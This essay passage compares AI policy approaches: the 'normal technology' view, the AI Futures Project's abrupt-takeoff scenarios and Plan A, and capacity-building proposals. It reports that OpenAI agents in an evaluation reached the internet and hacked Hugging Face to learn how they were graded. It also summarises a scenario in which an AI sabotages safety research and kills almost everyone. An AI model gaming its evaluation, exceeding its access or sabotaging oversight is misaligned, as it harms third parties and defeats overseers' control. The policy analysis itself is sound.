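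However, Kapoor and Narayanan expect mild restrictions to grow. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable ones. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to commercial models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance at what point they would stop adding restrictions.

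Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much effort nonproliferation can take. It has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. They see no equivalent constraint on AI, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can catch up within months. They add that the nuclear regime did not have to be rebuilt every few years, whereas a government that applied nonproliferation to AI would face demands to do the same for each powerful digital technology that followed.

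Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This example favours their side because encryption mostly protects the people who use it. They also mention a less favourable example. After the invention of dynamite led to a wave of terrorism, the United States expanded FBI surveillance, and the public accepted it. The history doesn't support a general rule for or against new government powers, and Kapoor and Narayanan conclude only that extraordinary intervention shouldn't be the automatic response.

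Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that nonproliferation can gain only a few months is more relevant to takeoff speed. A few months are hardly worth the effort if takeoff lasts twenty years, but they are a large part of the time available if it lasts one year, and hospitals and power companies could use them to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But their argument that the delay is too short to be worthwhile depends on takeoff being gradual.

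### Attackers don't have to wait

The American journalist Derek Thompson accepts about half of the argument that AI is a normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI. He noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asked what would happen if the essay was wrong, and cited the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028.

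Thompson's main objection, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount it in their reply, is that AI acquires abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He argues that some of these are already dangerous in hacking and biology, so the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers little protection against this kind of risk. A hospital may take years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack it without any such reorganisation.

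On misuse, they therefore rely on the balance between attack and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their evidence comes mainly from computer security. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster, and paid outsiders to report them, but nobody restricted access to computers. Companies later gained automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. For years, these tools have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

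Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers could get the same protection by training models to refuse dangerous requests. A marketer and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email, so a model has no basis for refusing only the fraudster. The recipient's email filter and browser have a better chance of catching the fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan would also defend against biological attacks at a later stage, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

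Computer security recovered, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think AI may upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs is a further difficulty for their theory, because it also delays defences against attacks. Finding a flaw can be quick, but a defence works only after someone installs it, and a small hospital changes its computer systems slowly. Fuzzers caused less trouble partly because defenders had years to adopt them.

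Organisations may be adopting AI faster than they are defending against its risks. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December report from the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can protect against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that adoption figures for high-risk fields often reflect harmless tasks. Many of the doctors who use AI, for example, use it to transcribe their notes. Such tasks may account for some of the growth in infrastructure too, but "core functioning" suggests more consequential uses. The report is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it strengthens their case that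 resilience needs more attention.

### Why governments have neglected resilience

In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They had not yet seen concrete action from the US federal government even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

They attribute this to what resilience requires, which is legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, and many local decisions by people who run schools, hospitals and power stations. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the federal government bad at this kind of work. Restrictions on AI companies are easier because the president can impose some of them alone. They are also morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. The cost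 of resilience falls largely on taxpayers and on organisations such as hospitals, which are no more responsible for criminals' use of AI than the AI companies are.

This weakens the comparison between the two approaches. A resilience plan protects nobody if Congress doesn't fund better defences. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway to handle every later technology, and that a country that relied mainly on nonproliferation could be in serious trouble after a single breakthrough that made training cheap. That is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but it doesn't show that a government that has failed to build resilience should also go without restrictions.

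### Mixed beliefs and shared policies

Thompson combines slow economic change with serious danger, the sort of middle position that Narayanan and Kapoor usually distrust. In their 2025 guide, they describe their own view and that of *AI 2027* as coherent accounts of how technology changes the world, and warn that mixing the two may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

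They make a similar argument about compromise in policy. Governments would have to concentrate control over AI to contain a superintelligence, but spread it out to stop people from abusing AI, so a compromise could achieve neither. For example, a licence lenient enough to keep dozens of developers in business might not contain a superintelligence, and might still drive out the smallest developers.

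Their argument about beliefs proves less than it seems to. They write in the same guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can coherently accept one set without the other. By that standard, Thompson's position is coherent. A senator can also be unsure which of two worldviews is right without believing a mixture of them. That senator has no inconsistency to resolve, and can still look for a policy that works acceptably under both.

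Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same thing. They say that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in belief, and they acted on this by joining the *AI 2027* team in the statement published in *Asterisk*. They also say that even the easy measures will be very hard to carry out. If governments can't manage those, Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence prefer.

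The two sides seem unlikely to come to share the same beliefs, since they disagree even about how quickly AI is spreading now. People who think it is spreading quickly often cite ChatGPT's first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of those people were just curious, that the number had apparently only doubled a year later, and that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

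### Self-improvement and the incidents of 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about recursive self-improvement because they thought researchers were nowhere near it and expected outside limits to keep it from producing superintelligence. They have since given it more attention. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said their framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he added he wasn't losing sleep over the possibility.

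In September 2026, Narayanan went further in a Substack note about Anthropic's chart tracking the automation of its own work. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research and considers this essential for staying in control. He wrote that people need not approve every task, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end that control. He called such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training.

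This is a change from the original essay, which placed most of the risk in deployment. A rule against closed loops would apply inside a company, before it had released anything. The rule would mostly avoid the three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It would be precautionary, but the company running the loop would be directly responsible for any harm, and a legislature could pass the rule in the normal way. People who expect an abrupt takeoff worry about the same loop, so this restriction on developers might attract support from both sides.

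Incidents during testing also suggest that danger can begin before release. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got access to the internet during an evaluation. The agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. A law that took effect only at release would not have protected Hugging Face. A defender of the normal-technology view can still say that OpenAI failed to limit what its agents could reach, which is exactly the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

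In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, as an early warning of self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan had written in September that AI might overcome such limitations soon, so his argument did not depend on them.

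The new organisation will also study how to remove some of the bottlenecks its founders have long described. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, they want to know whether regulators can speed up drug testing too. Patients would benefit, but some of the delays that hold back useful products also give people time to notice dangerous ones. The founders acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they will have to work out which delays protect people when they design their reforms.

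## The view that preparing for an abrupt takeoff comes first

The AI Futures Project, the research group that produced *AI 2027*, thinks people will have much less time to notice danger. Its members expect AI companies to automate their own research within two to ten years, after which years of progress could take months. They also think the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, would be irreversible. Governments usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents. If the project is right on both points, that method will fail, and some defences will have to exist before anyone needs them.

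### A year from automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* tells this as a story, which Lifland summarises in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, with AI's help, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. In early 2027, AI comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading American company's model, which cuts the American lead to a few months. The company has superintelligence within about a year of automating coding.

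The company's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down while a rival is close behind. In one ending, they keep racing, the AI designs successors that share its goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to safer methods and keeps control.

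The second ending depends on luck. Lifland says the team tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), but struggled to make the international politics believable.

Lifland is less certain about speed than the story might suggest. His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives roughly a 20% chance that it will take ten years or more. He says slower takeoffs feel less pressing "because we can do stuff about them later". Someone could therefore prioritize preparing for an abrupt takeoff without thinking it more likely than a gradual one. But this reasoning depends on early measures not doing lasting damage if takeoff turns out to be gradual.

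In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more general argument for rapid change, based on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation used in the largest AI training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as productive each year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these increase the effective computation behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year.

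Such growth can go almost unnoticed until late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI did 1% as much research as people and that this ratio grew tenfold each year. AI would match people after two years and do ten times as much research as they did after three.

More research effort doesn't guarantee a proportional increase in the pace of progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Where progress is fast, they worry about how people would cope. They suggest that tenfold acceleration would be like living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

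### Replies to the normal-technology view

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion, while Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its systems and train its staff, whereas a doctor can simply ask ChatGPT to check a treatment plan. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

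Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about adoption figures apply to these surveys too. The project's better argument is that its scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hardly at all on most of the economy. AI companies are good at using AI, face few regulations and already work with their own newest models. If one of them built a superintelligence, it would matter little if hospitals took another forty years to reorganise.

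Evidence about hospitals therefore can't refute the project's central claim. It is more relevant to how quickly a company could turn a superintelligence into new medicines or power stations. The project suggests that the superintelligence could help by influencing officials to cut red tape. That presumably requires unusual skill at persuasion, and persuasion is one of the abilities where Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people.

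Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn many things from the real world, where mistakes can cause harm, and that this is why self-driving cars took more than two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how little the software learned from each example, and future AI may learn more. But teenagers start with brains shaped by evolution and about sixteen years' experience of moving around. The comparison shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI will achieve it soon.

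In a condensed interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says inefficient learning matters less in AI research because researchers can generate huge amounts of data. If he is right, the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could slow most of the economy without slowing the self-improvement loop much.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the distinction between "speculative" risks, whose true probability might be zero, and ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor put nuclear war in the ordinary group. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%, so those estimates also depend on personal judgement. The project grants that AI is the harder case, but considers the difference one of degree.

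Its main example of the danger of waiting is Covid. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described one group of people who extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, and another who noted that most alarming predictions fail and that this one depended on several unproven assumptions. The project admits that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people not treat uncertainty as proof of safety.

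This is a fair criticism of anyone who would ignore AI takeover until researchers had proved it possible. It applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, which include early warning systems and research to reduce the uncertainty. The Covid example also makes the project's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because epidemiologists in March 2020 had case counts and records of earlier pandemics.

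The two sides disagree most about whether people can control an AI with the wrong goals. The project accepts restrictions and monitoring as a useful early defence, but expects them to fail against superintelligence. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs good locks but also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. Kokotajlo worries most about the kind of deception described earlier, because testing might never reveal it. He therefore thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short.

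### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its answer, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. The governments begin with new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. Inspectors ensure that the chips go only to licensed customers.

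The two governments then trace existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and many of the rest can be found through sales records. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of the chips. The chips go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can inspect the other's. Devices installed there show what the chips are doing. Alexander says this verification technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

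Devices ordered at the start of a one-year takeoff could arrive after it had ended, like the licensing agency in the earlier example. This is a good reason to start early.

The missing 1.5% of chips could still support a secret project, though the AI Futures Project calculates that with so little computing power it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their AI research, which the people running a secret project could read. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this policy with three alternatives and concedes that publication would not keep algorithms secure. Banning research that needs large amounts of computation would avoid the problem, but would also rule out new training runs. The plan favours full publication, which would leave the public very well informed for debates about whether a system is safe.

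With the inspections in place, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. For some years, huge numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other AI systems watch them. This pace is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, since in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

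Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for much longer. Arms-control agreements break down, as New START did when Russia and the United States let it expire in 2026. A secret project would make more progress the longer the pause lasted, and cheaper training would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of people inspectors could not find. To limit the damage if the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants the governments to destroy the data centres built under it. Otherwise, the governments would return to the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

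The plan's supporters think it is unlikely to happen and would be risky if it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. If it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The United States and China may find it harder to agree on a deal than to verify compliance through inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

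Some critics think the plan is too weak. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal limits on what researchers could tell one another. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits would damage public debate about the risks, but did not rule them out. The scenario also includes a much longer halt, Plan S, which the same author said might be better than Plan A.

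### The cost if takeoff is gradual

Alexander admits that if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything and none of this really matters". That is too generous to the plan, because its rules would still matter a great deal to the people living under them.

Some of the losses would be small. A government that bought verification devices it never needed would have wasted a few billion dollars. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. He compares them to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which irritate doctors but have not made the country a police state. He expects chipmakers, now about as heavily regulated as the average industry, to become more heavily regulated than 95% of industries.

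Other parts could do harm. From 2030, the two countries would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a gradual takeoff, society would lose one of the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor want for resilience, even though there would be no superintelligence to contain. The plan would also eventually let either government shut down AI chips in the other's country, which would be a serious weakness if hospitals and power companies had come to depend on them. And if ordinary computers became numerous enough to train dangerous AI, governments might tax them to limit production.

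Plan A's ban on open-weight models is stricter than the position the AI Futures Project took in 2025, when it said it was happy to focus on corporate AI, which it expected to become dangerous long before open models did. To compensate for the ban, Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, so that any company with enough computing power could build a comparable system. Alexander doubts that this will work. He warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication rule, which would concentrate power in the way both camps fear.

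His main answer to the charge that the plan is premature is that nobody intends to carry it out yet. In the scenario, politicians don't seriously consider the deal until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become obvious. Until then, supporters would explain the idea and take low-risk, reversible steps. Rodriguez and Cox list some of these, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government.

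Those three would be useful in a gradual takeoff too. The same list includes limits on how companies use their computing power, such as reserving 80% for customers and 20% for research. That would slow research directly, and in a gradual takeoff it would delay better products every year it stayed in force.

The answer also depends on the danger becoming obvious in time. One reader complained on Astral Codex Ten that the plan should have said how its advice would change with the observed rate of progress. "When the danger is obvious" is a poor trigger because people who disagree about takeoff will also disagree about what is obvious, and the verification devices might come too late. Building them now would reduce that risk without committing anyone to the rest of the plan.

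### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think governments need to prepare only for alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. Their test is that a problem can wait if superintelligence will arrive in time to help with it and if today's opportunities to deal with it will still exist then.

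An attempt to seize power fails the first part of the test. A small group might use AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Other problems fail the second part. Treaties can take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, and the rules countries write now for autonomous weapons may affect the size of later drone armies.

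Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour early work that would make superintelligence useful sooner or to more people. For example, governments could fix purchasing rules that stop officials from using advanced AI, because even a few months' delay could matter in an intelligence explosion. But MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

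The decision to wait also depends on takeoff being abrupt. If AI transforms drug discovery in three years, extra spending on older methods will have achieved little, but if it takes thirty, waiting will have deprived patients of medicines that those methods could have found. Most of the work that MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start now is less risky, because limits on seizing power and better-informed officials are valuable at any speed of takeoff.

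### Whether the earliest dates deserve the most effort

Another common argument is that people should focus on scenarios where AI arrives very soon, because the risk would be highest and the fewest people would be ready. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by two authors, challenges this argument. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how much good a given effort would do in each. They expect takeoff to be slower in the later worlds.

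For efforts to prevent AI takeover, they calculate the benefit as

benefit = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

People often consider only the first term. The authors estimate that the second term is 30–50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to seize power. It falls again in the 2045 world, where they think China and other authoritarian states would have more influence. So cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

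The authors think researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and should focus on the near term. Funders should focus on a time closer to 2035, because it takes time to build organisations that can spend large sums well. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for later still.

The figures are very rough. The two authors' estimates of the chance of a near-best future differ by a factor of three to five, although both rank 2035 first. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day. The estimates also leave out the probability of each date, which a government would have to include. If a government thought 2027 was twice as likely as 2035, that would outweigh a 50% advantage for 2035.

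The distinction between researchers and funders is more useful than the numbers. A legislature is more like a funder, because it can spend a lot but needs years to pass budgets and hire people. Even a government that took *AI 2027* seriously might therefore do more good by preparing for an intelligence explosion in the 2030s.

### Is it cheaper to over-prepare?

The case for putting abrupt takeoff first depends heavily on the claim that a government loses some money and growth if it prepares unnecessarily, but may lose everything if it fails to prepare. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument even for readers who expect a crisis only in 50 or 100 years. People now wish, for example, that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and used fewer antibiotics.

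The argument can be made exact. Let C be the cost of preparing if takeoff is gradual, B the benefit if it is abrupt, and p the probability that it is abrupt. Preparing is better than waiting when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

In the earlier invented example, standing capacity beats reacting to harms once p exceeds 12.5%. Licensing loses 40 points in a gradual takeoff and gains 60 in an abrupt one, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 40%. If licensing achieved only half its expected benefit, the threshold would rise to 57%. The asymmetry may therefore not justify licensing, even where it easily justifies auditors and response plans.

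Sarma and colleagues at RAND support part of the argument. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and plans for a hard case often prove useful in an easier one. But their report also gives reason for doubt, because if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, it may arrive before much of the preparation is finished. B would then be small in the future that is supposed to justify preparing. Sarma and colleagues treat this risk as a reason to prepare faster.

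They also point out that officials who accept the same forecast, and so agree on p, may still disagree about B or C. Sarma and colleagues want governments to judge safety measures by whether new AI capabilities change existing risks, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. Expecting powerful AI would not by itself justify a particular restriction.

The comparison is also less one-sided when over-preparing could itself be disastrous. A government with lasting control over who may train AI could abuse that power, and long delays would leave people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war that better AI might help prevent. Alexander makes the second point himself, although he thinks it is a reason to avoid delays of centuries rather than decades. Once C includes a small chance of permanent dictatorship, both outcomes could be irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't decide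 between them. This is a serious problem for the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, but it hardly affects the case for developing verification devices that governments may never switch on.

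## The view that governments should build capacity and keep their options open

A third approach to AI policy is to avoid betting on a takeoff speed. Its supporters want governments to acquire the staff, information and legal powers to cope with either kind of takeoff, and to leave the most burdensome restrictions until there is better evidence that they are needed. Verification devices that governments may never switch on fit this approach. In the earlier invented example, it was the policy of standing capacity, with or without restrictions that take effect when a trigger is met. The approach avoids an argument about how likely each kind of takeoff is, but it depends on governments finishing their preparations in time and not abusing the powers they acquire.

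### Which policies depend on the forecast

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a technique nobody uses today. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends in capabilities, and forums for working with other countries. These investments stay useful because they don't commit anyone to a particular kind of AI.

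Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it is further away. Sarma and colleagues don't reject these policies, but they ask officials to state openly which timeline a policy assumes and to reconsider it as evidence accumulates.

This sorting is mainly about timelines, and a policy can be robust to timelines without being robust to takeoff speed. A testing agency that opened in 2027 could be ready for AGI in 2030 or in 2050, but if takeoff lasted only a few months, the agency might have time for just one round of tests.

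Sarma and colleagues also propose different timing for different types of policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before its developer releases it, so government testers need access before release and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Economic adjustment can follow observed effects such as job losses, as long as governments have set up the programmes beforehand. Support for innovation should continue whatever the forecasts, because research programmes and computing infrastructure take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them is expensive.

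Sarma and colleagues want the United States to keep its lead in AI, so they treat support for domestic AI research as worthwhile on any timeline. People who expect an abrupt takeoff have good reason to disagree. If automated research is about to produce superintelligence, subsidies for AI research could bring it sooner and leave less time to prepare. Funding government expertise does not have this drawback, so it is a more robust policy.

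*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, also looks for measures that hold up whether AI is mostly hype, a normal technology, or something that could lead to superintelligence. FAS recommends building government capacity first, including extra staff for crises, because every other measure depends on it. It also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. The same question applies to anyone who wants to wait, since an open option is useful only if there is still time to use it.

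### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, propose a legislative programme based on this approach. They want democratic governments to avoid overregulation for now while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they might need later.

The argument for this view rests on four assumptions. First, AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Second, nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military as well as civilian uses. Fourth, governments need years to build the capacity for oversight, because they have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing facilities and draft legal powers carefully. A government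 that waits until the danger is unmistakable will therefore probably be too late to respond proportionately.

The "radical" part is how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They call for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital", in a passage that Clark (2026) quotes with approval in *Import AI 456*. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome would easily justify its cost. This is a good argument about money, but political capital is harder to find. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Even a government with an unlimited budget would have to decide which of their proposals to put forward first.

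Most of the powers Winter and Bullock would create now would help the government gather information. Companies would have to publish some information about their safety practices and report more sensitive details privately to an agency, and auditors would later check both. Employees could warn the government about serious risks without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

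They would also give the main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a legal mandate and more money. The government would write voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft, and could make meeting them a condition of federal contracts. Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Governments would keep stronger measures in reserve. Legislators or regulators could write if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. A "reserve corps" of experts from private companies could advise the government in an emergency. Agencies could also update key definitions without a new law. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, shows why this might matter. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the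 Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to change the threshold.

Flexibility has a drawback here too. Winter and Bullock think the $100 million limit was probably there to reassure small companies that the law would not affect them. A threshold that an agency can lower at any time would not give them the same assurance.

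Winter and Bullock deliberately avoid proposing a major expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry, because they take seriously the risk that a government could use control of AI to entrench itself. This is a sensible precaution, but in an abrupt takeoff, an agency might learn from a company's report that AI systems were about to start building their successors without human oversight, yet have no legal power to stop them. An if-then rule could provide that power, but Winter and Bullock don't propose a particular trigger or say what should happen when it occurs. Without such a rule, the agency would have to ask for a new law during a takeoff that might last only a year.

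Their approach is not neutral between the two camps either. They oppose strict licensing today partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be an exception has little reason to accept that argument. In a July article on AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) acknowledges that supporters of stricter rules will find the plan too weak, but says they should still prefer it to the status quo. That seems right as long as passing the mild measures doesn't make legislators less willing to pass stronger ones.

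### Which capabilities to build first

A government that wants to keep its options open can still prepare for the wrong crisis. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid, which people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to show the danger of preparing for whichever crisis seems most likely. In a pilot study that August, they tried instead to identify government capabilities that would help in many different AI crises.

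They chose four classes of threat and described each along three axes, with two possibilities per axis. For each class, they then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This was meant to stop them from choosing only familiar dangers. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios had involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also heavily weighted toward it.

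| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse | Harm is tangible or intangible | Recursive self-improvement has or has not happened |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor does or does not have authority to use the capability this way | AI acts autonomously or a person approves the action |
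| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyber | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse | Autonomous or human-approved |

If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. The design implies 32 scenarios, but the team gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a target, such as containing an AI system after its deployment. They listed 65 of these. For each capability in each scenario, raters first had to answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

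- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?

They then gave two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measures the harm that the government's action would cause. A score of 1 means only financial and operational costs, while 3 means harm that lasts for years after the action ends or falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

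From these ratings, the team can count how often a capability meets a given standard. Two of the rules are:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

insurance count = number of scenarios in which N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

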